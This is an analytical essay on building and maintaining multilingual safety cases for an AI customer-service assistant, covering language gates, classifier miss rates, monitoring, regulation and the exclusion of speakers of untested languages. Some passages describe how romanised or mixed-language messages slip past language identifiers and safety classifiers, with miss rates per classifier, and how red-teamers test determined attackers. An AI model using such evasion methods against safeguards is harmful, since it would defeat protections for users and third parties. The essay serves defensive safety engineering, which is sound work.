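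Suppose the gate misses 60% of messages in romanised Hindi, which the company has excluded. If 2,000 of the day's 10,000 harmful messages are written in romanised Hindi instead of a declared language, 1,200 of them pass the gate and 480 also pass the classifier. The total rises from 483 to about 866, although only 0.2% of all traffic has changed language. If the assistant answered all 480, the company would reach almost five times its limit of 100 per million.

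A hostile user can also try repeatedly, then reuse or share whatever works, so the top claim has a separate condition for determined users. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the effort an attack takes instead of average traffic. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each tester gets and how many hours it takes. The developer then estimates whether that much work would deter a real attacker. The testers should be more skilled than the novices they stand in for, and should earn more when they succeed.

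For the parcel company, a team of English speakers would overestimate the effort required. The testers need to be able to change script, mix languages and put part of a request in a photograph.

### Failures that coincide

Multiplying 10% by 40% assumes that the classifier does no worse on the messages the gate missed than on other out-of-scope messages, but the same feature of a message can defeat both checks.

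Romanisation is one such feature. Three of the four language identifiers in *CHALIS* scored zero on Russian and other Slavic languages written in Latin letters. The gate would still stop a message mislabelled as an excluded language, but would admit one mislabelled as English.

Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, measured the effect on classifiers. They wrote the same Bangla prompts in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in a mixture of languages. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that each classifier labelled safe:

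| Classifier | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| BanglaShield | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Romanisation roughly doubled the misses of PolyGuard and IndicGuard but slightly reduced those of Llama Guard 3. BanglaShield, which Kabir and colleagues trained on all three forms, missed almost none, so the weakness can be fixed. These results probably overstate how well BanglaShield would perform with customers, because its training and test prompts came from the same collections and the same software romanised both, while customers spell less consistently.

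The two sets of tests used different languages, so they don't show how often a gate and a classifier fail together. An invented example shows how much it could matter. Suppose 80% of harmful out-of-scope messages use ordinary spelling and 20% are romanised:

| | Gate misses | Classifier misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spelling (80%) | 2.5% | 30% | 0.75% |
| Romanised (20%) | 40% | 80% | 32% |
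| All messages | 10% | 40% | 7% |

The averages are still 10% and 40%, but both checks miss 7% of the messages, not 4%. Of the 200 harmful out-of-scope messages a day, 14 get through instead of eight. The correct formula is:

P(both miss) = P(gate misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the gate missed)

If the company has not measured the last term, it should set that term to 1. The two checks together cannot miss more messages than the gate alone, so the cautious figure is 10% of 200, or 20 messages a day.

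The classifier and the assistant can also fail together. When Kabir and colleagues screened each model's prompts with that model's own classifications, harmful compliance fell by only about five percentage points. Using one model as both guard and assistant may therefore add little protection.

Separate models don't guarantee independence either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, especially when they are more accurate. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar result from a 1986 experiment, in which 27 programmers wrote the same program without consulting one another. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

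The company's argument therefore includes the assistant's compliance rate on the requests that the classifier missed. The invented figure of 5% for this rate is twice the limit for harmful requests in general. Measuring the rate takes many prompts, because a classifier that misses 5% of harmful requests yields only 300 misses from 6,000.

The company can now check the top claim. In typed messages, 5% of 475 is about 24 harmful answers a day, and the 20 out-of-scope messages bring the total to 44, well below the limit of 100. For a million photographs with the same gate rates, the higher miss rate gives about 69 harmful answers in scope and 89 in total. If the gate missed 20% of out-of-scope photographs, the total would be 109, which is over the limit. Before launch, the company would then have to improve the gate, improve text extraction, or narrow the photograph channel.

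### What to monitor

All these rates can change after launch. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain how UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, handles this. Engineers attach a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, they treat the claim as false and investigate. The parcel company might use these:

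| Measurement | Threshold | Claim to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Languages in a random sample of 3,000 admitted messages a week, read by people | Any undeclared language above 0.5% | Gate |
| Messages on which the gate abstains because it is unsure | A rise of one quarter in a month | Gate |
| Complaints per 1,000 customers, by language | Twice the English rate | Typed messages, photographs or fallback |
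| Native speakers' audit of 300 replies a month in each language | More than three replies with an undeclared language | Outputs |
| Confirmed harmful answers, by language and channel | Above the limit for that language | Top claim |

A rise in abstentions can give early warning, but by the time a harmful answer is confirmed, harm may already have happened. Under UL 4600, measuring only past harm is not enough. Ratiu and colleagues warn that a claim can be false even when its measurement looks fine. They suggest recording every serious incident that no measurement predicted, because each one reveals a gap in the monitoring.

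The thresholds should apply to each language separately. If 5% of a million messages are in Swahili, the company could give 100 harmful answers, all in Swahili, without exceeding its overall limit, a rate of one in every 500 Swahili messages. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) makes a similar adjustment for aircraft, setting separate thresholds for particular operating conditions and for each safeguard.

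Denney and Pai worry mainly about practical drift, in which staff relax safeguards a little at a time to improve service. No accident follows, so the change seems safe. In the gate example, if managers respond to complaints by setting the gate to pass 99.5% of in-scope messages instead of 97%, it will miss 6,000 out-of-scope messages a day instead of 2,000. Customers would be happier and months might pass without an incident, but the system would no longer be the one the board approved.

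Native speakers have to read the replies because automatic scores can be badly wrong. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) compares an automatic measure of similarity in meaning with native speakers' ratings of replies in romanised Indian languages. One model returned an English recipe unchanged. The automatic measure gave it 0.98 out of 1, but the native speaker gave it 0 out of 12. A natural reply in romanised Hindi got a lower automatic score, 0.84, but the speaker gave it 11 out of 12. These are selected examples, but a company relying on the automatic score would have preferred the unchanged recipe to the Hindi reply.

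### What should reopen the argument?

Some changes should prompt engineers to revisit the argument before any measurement changes. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid divide this process into two phases. Engineers first mark the evidence or context that has changed and trace it up to every claim that relies on it. They then repair the argument, checking whether each repair damages another part of it. This lets them address a change without rewriting the whole safety case.

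| Change | What the company has to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version or system prompt | Refusals, reply languages and resistance to determined users |
| New classifier or threshold | Misses and false alarms in each language, and the assistant's answers to the requests the new classifier misses |
| New channel, such as speech | Conversion, gate and classifier together; combinations with existing channels; a marker test |
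| Growth in an undeclared language | The gate's miss rate for that language, the fallback wording and staffing |

Even if the new classifier misses only 5%, as the old one did, it may miss different requests, and the assistant may comply with more of the ones it misses. The company therefore has to retest the assistant, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The company can usually keep its evidence about the fallback wording.

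People's habits can also invalidate a claim. Kelly and McDermid give the example of British train drivers, who may learn to cancel a warning buzzer without thinking. In the gate example, 62% of stopped messages were in scope, so employees who review them could easily start approving everything.

Lee and colleagues propose a reusable argument for updates. It builds on earlier work on dynamic safety cases, which developers revise as the system changes. The top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The evidence is a controlled update process, no significant decline from the previous version, live measurements within limits set in advance, and a record of who approved the change. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes systems in which monitoring can start this work automatically.

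The parcel company may not know when to start revising its argument because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a model's supplier can change the model without notice. The company should stay on one version of the model where it can, and otherwise run a small set of test prompts every day to detect changes.

It also needs a deadline. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer one month. In their simulation, a method that defeated every safeguard took three months to push the risk over the limit, because the attackers needed a long time to cause harm. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow for harms that happen quickly. A single answer can help someone steal a parcel, so the company might switch off photographs on the day it finds a serious fault and restore them after retesting.

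### Languages the monitor cannot see

The easiest way to track the language mix is to count the gate's own labels, but the undercount is largest for the languages the gate recognises worst. Suppose its identifier recognises only 10% of romanised Hindi messages and labels the rest English. When romanised Hindi reaches 5% of traffic, the dashboard shows 0.5%. On a service with a million messages a day, an alert set at 0.5% would not go off until 50,000 of them were in romanised Hindi.

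The share of messages that the gate stops may not reveal growth in romanised Hindi. The gate already stops 3% of in-scope messages by mistake. If it also stops 3% of romanised Hindi messages, the overall share stays the same however much romanised Hindi replaces English.

Smaller languages can be undercounted in a similar way, because language identifiers favour the larger of two related languages. In *CHALIS*, GlotLID gave the label Portuguese to 97% of sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Galician. None of those labels is wrong, but a company using them to count its customers by language would conclude that it had almost no Galician customers.

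There may be many missing messages. *Script Gap* (2025) examines a health service in India that uses language models to judge how urgently people need care. The service's users wrote mainly in romanised text, and the models performed 8.6% worse on it on average. If the parcel company's Hindi speakers write the same way, its declared scope leaves out most of their messages, and its monitor may count those messages as English.

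Complaints have the same weakness if customers can make them only through the assistant, because a Tagalog speaker's complaint about the gate would first have to pass the gate. The company should also collect complaints by telephone and post, and ask its call-centre staff which languages they hear.

The best check is the random sample that people read, because the identifier doesn't affect which messages are chosen. A language with a true share of 0.5% should appear about 15 times in 3,000 messages. The readers must include people who can recognise romanised Hindi, and they should refer anything they can't identify to someone else instead of marking it as misspelt English. The company can then compare their labels with the identifier's. If readers find 15 messages in romanised Hindi and the identifier recognised two of them, the company knows that the language is present and that its dashboard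 can't be trusted to track it.

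## Who must declare and test the scope, the model provider or the deployer?

Much of the parcel company's safety case depends on a model that another firm trained. The provider, which trained the model, and the deployer, which builds a product on it, each have information the other lacks. If they don't agree on who tests which languages, each can assume the other has done the testing.

### What each company can know and do

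The provider chooses the training data and trains the model to refuse harmful requests, so it can find out how much Swahili the data contains and whether any of the refusal training was in Swahili. It can also test the model once for every deployer. If 200 deployers each ran 600 Swahili prompts on the same model, they would grade 120,000 answers to learn roughly what the provider could have learned from 600.

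The provider's result is only a rough guide because a system prompt or a classifier can change it, as the two results for Claude Fable 5.1 showed. Only the deployer can test its finished product. The deployer also knows who its customers are, chooses markets and input channels, and receives complaints.

How the provider distributes the model also matters. A provider that hosts its model can look for failures and fix them, but it can also change the model while a deployer is relying on old test results. A downloaded copy doesn't change, so the deployer's results stay valid for longer. But Meta says in its FAQ that it can't see what goes into or comes out of downloaded Llama models unless someone shares it, so if a copy gives dangerous answers in Swahili, Meta won't know until somebody reports them.

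### The language clause in Llama 4

The model card accompanying Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) names 12 supported languages. Six are European (English, Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese), and the other six are Hindi, Arabic, Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Tagalog. Meta pretrained the model on 200 languages. The card classes use in any language beyond the 12 as "out-of-scope", in the same paragraph as illegal uses and uses that the licence prohibits.

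A note then lets developers fine-tune the model, or train it further, for other languages if they comply with the licence and the acceptable use policy. They must ensure that they use it in those languages "in a safe and responsible manner". Meta doesn't specify a test, a number of prompts or an acceptable failure rate. The licence does require anyone who distributes a fine-tuned version to put "Llama" at the beginning of its name.

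The note doesn't make clear whether a developer may use the model in Swahili without fine-tuning it. The licence agreement grants broad rights to use the model and doesn't itself mention languages, so the clause looks more like a description of intended use than a ban. A company that wants certainty has to ask Meta.

The card has a similar limit for images. Meta tested image understanding with up to five input images, and developers who allow more are responsible for the risks and should do further testing. A customer who photographs all six sides of a damaged parcel would exceed that limit, so the parcel company should cap uploads at five or test larger sets. The FAQ describes the 12 languages as those for "text to text applications", so although the model accepts images and supports Hindi, it is unclear whether Meta supports Hindi writing in a photograph.

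Even for the 12 languages, the card contains little safety evidence. It gives each model's average score on a multilingual maths test (90.6 for Llama 4 Scout and 92.3 for Llama 4 Maverick) and mentions multilingual specialists on the red team, but it reports no refusal rate for any language. Meta ran its safety evaluations on systems that combined Llama with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The eight languages listed for Llama Guard do not include Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog or Vietnamese. The parcel company therefore shouldn't add Tagalog to its declared scope just because Meta supports it.

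English was the only officially supported language for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Meta trained them mainly on English and says it does not expect them to perform as well in other languages. Llama 3.1 raised the number of supported languages to eight. The English-only limit was largely a warning about poor quality, which a Swahili speaker might have noticed in the first reply. A model pretrained on 200 languages may answer in fluent Swahili, so customers would no longer see poor quality as a sign that Meta promises nothing about Swahili.

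### Does the clause manage risk or only move responsibility?

There is a good case that Meta's clause manages risk. Meta can't watch downloaded copies, so a written limit is one of the few ways it can influence how people use them. A developer who reads Meta's list learns that Swahili needs its own tests. Google doesn't name the "140 languages" it cites for Gemma 3, so a developer couldn't learn this from that figure. The clause also gives the testing to the deployer, which is in the best position to do it because it knows whether its Swahili-speaking customers will ask about parcels or medicines and can hire testers who understand the setting. Meta advises developers to test for their own applications and offers them classifiers to add.

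The opposing argument is that the clause shifts responsibility without reducing the risk. It has no technical effect, and customers are unlikely to read the model card. Meta's suggested system prompt template lists the 12 languages but also instructs the model to "Respond in the language the user speaks to you in". A developer who copies it has told the model to answer Swahili messages in Swahili. Under the licence, Meta supplies the model "as is", and the licensee alone is responsible for deciding whether a use is appropriate.

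The deployer also takes on this responsibility without the information it needs. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which scores Meta's disclosures about Llama 4, gives no credit for the languages in the training data because Meta did not disclose each language's share. A deployer who knows only that the data covers 200 languages can't tell how much of it is in Swahili.

Meta's clause mostly shifts responsibility to developers, because Meta neither sets a test for new languages nor publishes results for the 12 it supports. Meta could change this without supporting more languages. It could publish refusal rates for the 12, which would give developers a standard to compare their own Swahili results with. It could also rewrite the template so that the model offers a supported language when someone writes in an unsupported one.

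### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some providers publish a list of languages. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model or a substantially modified version. The report must include:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it;
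- the release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it supports;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

A system card or model card can serve as the report. The section doesn't define "supported", and it doesn't require the developer to name the languages it tested or list input modalities. The developer of a model that takes photographs and speech as input and outputs text can report only "text", which would tell a deployer nothing about two of the riskiest channels. Llama 4's card would meet the language requirement more clearly than the Fable 5.1 card, which calls Claude "multilingual".

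The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They don't have to disclose which languages they used in those assessments. Only these large developers face civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. The parcel company has no duties under the law because it has not trained a frontier model.

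*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice (Ziosi, 2026), explains that the law relies on companies to disclose evidence about their risk management and lets government bodies check it. Officials could check a list of supported languages but would have no list of tested languages to compare it with.

The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply six by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. For Llama 4, this gives:

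- Scout: 6 × (17 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 4 × 10²⁴
- Maverick: 6 × (17 × 10⁹) × (22 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴

The larger figure is about 4% of the threshold. If Meta released Llama 4 today, SB 53 would not require the list of languages on its model card.

Much more capable models can also fall below the threshold. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations, according to a December statement by its chief science officer reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so it is comparable with the legal definition. SB 53 therefore doesn't require a language list for those models. Anthropic has not said which ones they are, so outsiders can't tell whether the law covers a particular Claude model.

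Anthropic considers the threshold too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish warned it could miss capable models. The company has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to the article, but Llama 4 would fall below even that threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. Its review covers which models and developers count as "frontier", so the resulting changes could extend the law to more models without adding tested languages to the report.

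### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act uses "provider" more broadly. A company that builds an assistant on another firm's model and offers it under its own name is the provider of that AI system, while the other firm is the provider of the model. The parcel company would therefore be a provider under the Act if it opened its assistant to customers in Germany.

A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the conditions of use. The provider can specify languages as part of this. But the provider of a high-risk system must also assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Suppose a company sells software for sorting job applications and lists only English. Some applicants will send CVs in Polish or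 Turkish, so the company has to consider what the software will do with them, even if it declares those languages out of scope.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses, but not answering questions about parcels. The parcel company's main duty would be to make clear to customers that they are talking to a machine, and a notice in English might not do that for someone who reads only Swahili.

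The provider of a general-purpose model such as Llama must give companies that build on it documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations. This documentation must cover the modality and format of inputs as well as outputs, which fills one gap in SB 53, but the requirements have no separate entry for languages. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes a form for this documentation.

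The code is voluntary. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission presents it as a practical way to comply. But only a harmonised standard, an official technical standard under the Act, would create a legal presumption that a provider complies, and the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models. A deployer that wants refusal rates by language will have to ask for them.

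Fine-tuning can make a downstream company the provider of a model. Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. By the same estimate as before, fine-tuning Llama 4 Maverick on 100 million tokens of Swahili would take about 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.0005% of the original. Few companies that add a language will come near the one-third threshold.

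Changing a system's use can have a larger effect. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), deployers take on the provider's obligations if they rebrand or substantially modify another company's system for a high-risk use, or repurpose it for one. If the parcel company bought a finished chatbot and used it to screen Swahili-speaking job applicants, it could take on these obligations without any fine-tuning.

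The EU changed several of the Act's deadlines in 2026, partly because the standards for high-risk systems were late. The current dates are:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Most other rules | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

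### Adding Swahili to a model that doesn't list it

Neither law specifically requires anyone to test the parcel company's assistant in Swahili. The company has to arrange this testing through its own safety case and, if the provider agrees, a contract.

Suppose the company moves its assistant to Llama 4 Maverick. Meta lists English and Hindi but not Swahili, and the company's earlier test results came from a different model, so it has to start again. A reasonable division of duties would be:

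| Step | Provider | Parcel company |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain | Discloses how much Swahili the training data contains, any refusal training in Swahili, and any test results, including bad ones | Asks for this in writing, along with permission to use the model in Swahili without fine-tuning |
| Test | Tests the model alone in every language it lists and shares its methods | Tests the finished product in Swahili, with its own system prompt, gate and classifier |
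| Declare | Lists tested languages separately from supported ones | States that the provider doesn't list Swahili and that the claim depends on the company's own tests |
| Report back | Warns deployers about known failures and about changes to the model | Sends the provider confirmed failures, with enough detail to reproduce them |

Meta may not reply to a small company that downloaded its model for free. The company should then record each unanswered question as unknown and not rely on training or tests that may not exist. It can still go ahead because its own tests can support the claim, though it will probably need more of them.

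In this invented example, the company first tests the unmodified model. Swahili speakers write 600 harmful requests, and the assistant complies with 24 of them. The observed rate is 4.0% and the 95% upper bound is about 5.6%, well above the claim's limit of 2.5%.

The company then fine-tunes the model on Swahili conversations, some with harmful requests and some with harmless ones. It tests the new version on 600 new prompts, because the model may have learned the answers to prompts it saw in training. This time the assistant complies with six, and the upper bound is 2.0%. The company also runs 300 harmless Swahili requests to check that the assistant hasn't started refusing everything.

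Fine-tuning in one language can weaken refusals in another, so the company has to repeat its English and Hindi tests. Suppose the original Maverick failed on 10 of 1,000 English prompts and the fine-tuned version fails on 24. The upper bound on the English failure rate is now about 3.4%, which exceeds the limit, even though fine-tuning brought Swahili within it.

The company could run both versions, sending Swahili messages to the fine-tuned model and everything else to the original. But the language identifier would then choose the model as well as enforce the language scope. If it mistook a Swahili message for English, the message would go to the version that failed the Swahili test. The company would have to measure how often this happens and decide which version should answer messages that mix English and Swahili. If that proves too complicated, the company can add English examples to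 the fine-tuning data and test everything again.

Once the results meet the limit, the entry in the scope statement might read: "Swahili (sw-KE, sw-TZ), typed text only. The model's provider does not list Swahili as a supported language, so our claim depends on our own tests of fine-tuned version 1.2 with system prompt 15. We do not rely on Llama Guard in Swahili."

After launch, the company should send Meta every Swahili answer that a speaker has confirmed is harmful, along with the prompt, model version and settings. It should also say whether the original model fails in the same way, since the fault may come from the company's fine-tuning. Meta has a channel for reporting outputs and a bug bounty programme. The company shouldn't publish the prompt, because it might work on other products built on Llama.

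Meta can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, but it can publish a warning and add the prompt to the tests for its next model. The deployer should report good results too, since they could give Meta a reason to run its own Swahili tests and add the language to the list.

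## Who is excluded by a narrow scope?

The parcel company could afford to test Swahili, but not every language its customers speak. If its gate blocks Tagalog, people who write in Tagalog lose a service that other customers have. If the gate lets Tagalog through, they have weaker protection, because nobody has tested the assistant or the classifier in Tagalog.

### The people outside a typical list

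Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Many of the others have few speakers, so the number of missing languages is a poor measure of how many people are affected. But typical lists also omit some very widely spoken languages. In February 2026, Anthropic named ten of the most widely spoken languages in India: Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil, Punjabi, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam and Urdu. Of these, Meta's list for Llama 4 includes only Hindi, as does Anthropic's refusal test for Claude Fable 5.1. Apple Intelligence supports none of them. In India's 2011 census, about 550 million people gave one of the nine languages other than Hindi as their mother tongue, though many of them also know Hindi or English.

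People already use AI in languages that the safety tests leave out. Anthropic's July 2026 study of Claude's values drew on conversations in the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, while its refusal test in September covered seven. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that India had become Anthropic's second-largest market by February. A national figure doesn't show how many people write in Tamil and how many in English, so a company can't use it to work out how many users a language limit would turn away.

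A narrow scope can also exclude people whose language is on the list. A company that declares Standard Arabic may turn away someone who writes as people speak in Cairo, and the parcel company turns away messages in romanised Hindi. Even customers who stay within the scope can lose service when the gate mislabels their messages or a classifier treats their script as a warning sign.

Migrants can meet every condition for an account and still write in an excluded language. A Filipino nurse in Manchester who sends parcels home is the kind of customer the company wants. Her British account satisfies the country limit, but the language gate still blocks messages in her first language.

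A voice channel doesn't help Deaf people who sign, and typed English may be hard for those who read it as a second language. British Sign Language has its own grammar and its own ISO code (bfi). To serve its users in that language, the company would have to accept video and test whether its software interprets signing correctly. Until then, it should at least include English written by Deaf signers in its English tests.

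### Should a safety case count exclusion as a harm?

*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems need to work equally well across languages because governments, hospitals and schools increasingly depend on them. The paper doesn't discuss safety cases, but its argument implies that a hospital's safety case should count patients who are harmed by getting no answer in their language, as well as those who get harmful answers.

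Safety engineers answer that a board or regulator relies on the safety case, so its author must narrow any unsupported claim, as the Goal Structuring Notation standard requires. On this view, adding Tagalog to the scope without tests is worse than leaving it out, because readers will believe the system's protections work in Tagalog when they may not.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the engineers' rule covers what the company may claim, while Bhatia and colleagues are concerned with whom the product serves. The company can refuse to claim that the assistant is safe in Tagalog and still report how many Tagalog speakers its gate turned away and how many of them later reached a person. The company's top claim already includes that the assistant does no serious harm when it declines a message, and these figures would be evidence for or against that. The figures would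 leave out customers who have stopped trying, so the company would also need to ask people who don't use the assistant.

A third argument is that exclusion perpetuates itself. If the gate blocks Tagalog, the company collects no Tagalog conversations, so it has nothing to build tests from and no evidence for extending the scope. The Frontier Model Forum makes part of this argument, saying that test material in other languages is often unavailable or lacks expert labels. Bhatia and colleagues make another part, saying that decisions about AI are largely confined to richer countries and to governments and companies, which leaves other people fewer chances to shape the tools.

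The company can weaken this cycle without offering the service in Tagalog. With customers' permission, it could keep the Tagalog messages its gate blocks and use them for testing. Those messages would show what people ask first, but not how a conversation develops.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Opening a service doesn't guarantee that safety work will follow. Facebook grew quickly in Myanmar while it had very little capacity to moderate posts in Burmese. In 2012, only 1.1% of people there used the internet. Six years later, Facebook had 18 million users there, about a third of the population, according to Stecklow's (2018) Reuters investigation, *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*.

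In 2014, Facebook had one content reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015. The reviewers in Manila who handled content from Myanmar spoke English, and one of them told Reuters that when they didn't understand a post, they said so and left the problem to Facebook. Automated detection also worked poorly, partly because of the way fonts displayed Burmese script. Facebook therefore depended heavily on users to report hate speech, as Reuters' *Facebook says it was too slow to fight hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) explains.

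Reuters found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and other Muslims. Some urged readers to exterminate them. In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces had begun a campaign of ethnic cleansing against the Rohingya. A year later, UN investigators concluded that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate in a country where "for most users Facebook is the Internet". According to Euronews (2018), they called the company's response "slow and ineffective", although it had improved in recent months.

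Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) names "wholly inadequate staffing" before 2017 as a significant factor in Facebook's failure to remove anti-Rohingya content, and also blames Facebook's algorithms for promoting that content. A chatbot has no news feed that shows one user's words to thousands of others, so a company that serves an untested language won't necessarily cause harm on this scale. The staffing failure applies more directly to chatbots, because a company without staff who can read a language can't tell what its product is doing in that language.

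The case supports the engineers' concern about offering a service without protections. It is also evidence against the hope that use will lead to testing, since moderation remained inadequate even though 18 million users had produced plenty of Burmese text and years of warnings.

But Facebook did not have to choose between excluding Burmese speakers and serving them unsafely. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, Amnesty cites an investigation that found only five Burmese speakers moderating content in April 2018, or one for every 3.6 million users. Devex's *Why Facebook needs more than technical fixes in Myanmar and beyond* reports that after the criticism, Facebook hired 99 native speakers of Myanmar's languages and began supporting the move from the Zawgyi font to standard Unicode. That is about one reviewer for every 180,000 users. With a net income of $15.9 billion in 2017, Facebook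 could have paid for these changes years earlier.

The improvement may not have lasted. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) followed 232 hateful Facebook posts that the group identified between August 2025 and July 2026. More than half disappeared before the group reported them, but over a third were still public after it had reported them and appealed. The sample isn't representative, and the group couldn't tell whether Facebook or the people who wrote the missing posts had deleted them. Facebook's own figures, which the group cites, show a sharp fall in proactive moderation after the company changed its global policy. Speakers of a language can therefore lose protection they had gained, and a safety case needs to include checks for this.

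### When is it better to serve?

The parcel company can compare the two choices for Tagalog with a simple calculation. Let *B* be the time the assistant saves a customer compared with getting no help, and *A* the time that the customer's best alternative would save. Let *h* be the share of conversations that do serious harm, and *H* the average harm in each of those, in the same units. Serving is better than declining when:

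B − A > h × H

Suppose a full answer in Tagalog saves 20 minutes and a harmful one does damage equal to 6,000 lost minutes, counting harm to people other than the customer. If Tagalog speakers have no alternative, the company does more good than harm as long as fewer than one conversation in 300 is harmful. If a Tagalog-speaking employee on the phone would save them 15 minutes, the assistant saves only five more, and the limit falls to one in 1,200.

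Now suppose the assistant can only look up a delivery date and put it in a fixed Tagalog sentence. This saves 12 minutes, and a wrong date wastes 60 minutes.

| Service in Tagalog | Alternative | Highest acceptable rate of harm | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers | None | 1 in 300 | About 900 |
| Full answers | Phone line | 1 in 1,200 | About 3,600 |
| Delivery dates in fixed wording | None | 1 in 5 | 14 |

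The last column uses the same 95% bound as the company's other tests and assumes the test conversations resemble real ones. All the figures are invented, and the results are sensitive to them. If a harmful answer were ten times as damaging, full answers would need about 9,000 tests even where customers have no alternative.

Under this calculation, the company can impose more risk on people who have fewer alternatives. Bhatia and colleagues, who want systems to work equally well in every language, would have good reason to object. The company can use the calculation to decide whether some service is better than none, but it shouldn't treat the looser risk limit as a permanent standard for Tagalog.

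Adding up minutes also leaves out who gains and who loses. In Myanmar, millions of people benefited from Facebook while the worst harm fell on the Rohingya, and a positive total would not have justified that harm. Where an answer could seriously harm someone outside the conversation, the company should first set a fixed limit on the rate of harm, and make this comparison only if the rate is below that limit.

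### Ways to extend the scope

Starting with low-risk functions helps customers soonest. On the figures above, the company needs 14 successful tests before it can offer delivery dates, compared with about 900 for full answers. Tagalog speakers should help decide which functions are low-risk, because the Frontier Model Forum warns that the same answer can be harmless in one country and dangerous in another. However, the company may stop there, leaving Tagalog speakers with only delivery dates for years.

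Paying native speakers to test the assistant leads to a fuller service in their language. If a speaker takes 15 minutes to write and grade each test and earns £30 an hour, 900 tests cost £6,750. That is affordable for a language with thousands of customers, but hard to justify for one with 50. Public money or a shared fund could pay for testing in smaller languages. Testing costs much more for subjects such as biological weapons, where the Forum says testers need native fluency and expert knowledge. The Forum suggests that national AI safety institutes could bring such people together and provide secure facilities.

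Test sets built by communities can cover questions a developer wouldn't think to ask. Bhatia and colleagues note that tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries, so a translated Western health test may barely mention it. They also describe Samiksha, a set of evaluations that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project created with Indian community health workers. Developers learned from the workers which terms people use and how long they like answers to be.

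Many deployers could share such a set, but the parcel company would learn little from it about stolen parcels. If the community publishes every question, developers may train on them, so the community will have to replace the questions regularly, as the Forum recommends. Communities also need something in return. Bhatia and colleagues complain that companies consult outside experts only sporadically and often fail to follow up. They want companies to publish detailed results and tell the communities what improved.

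Public dates cost almost nothing and make delay visible. They are also what the largest recent promise on languages lacks.

### The New Delhi commitments

On 19 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, leading AI companies announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, according to The Asia Group's *India’s AI Trajectory* (2026). They made voluntary pledges to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI and to strengthen evaluations across languages and cultures. For the second, companies are to work with governments and local organisations on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages, according to the Indian ministry, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed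 at global summit*.

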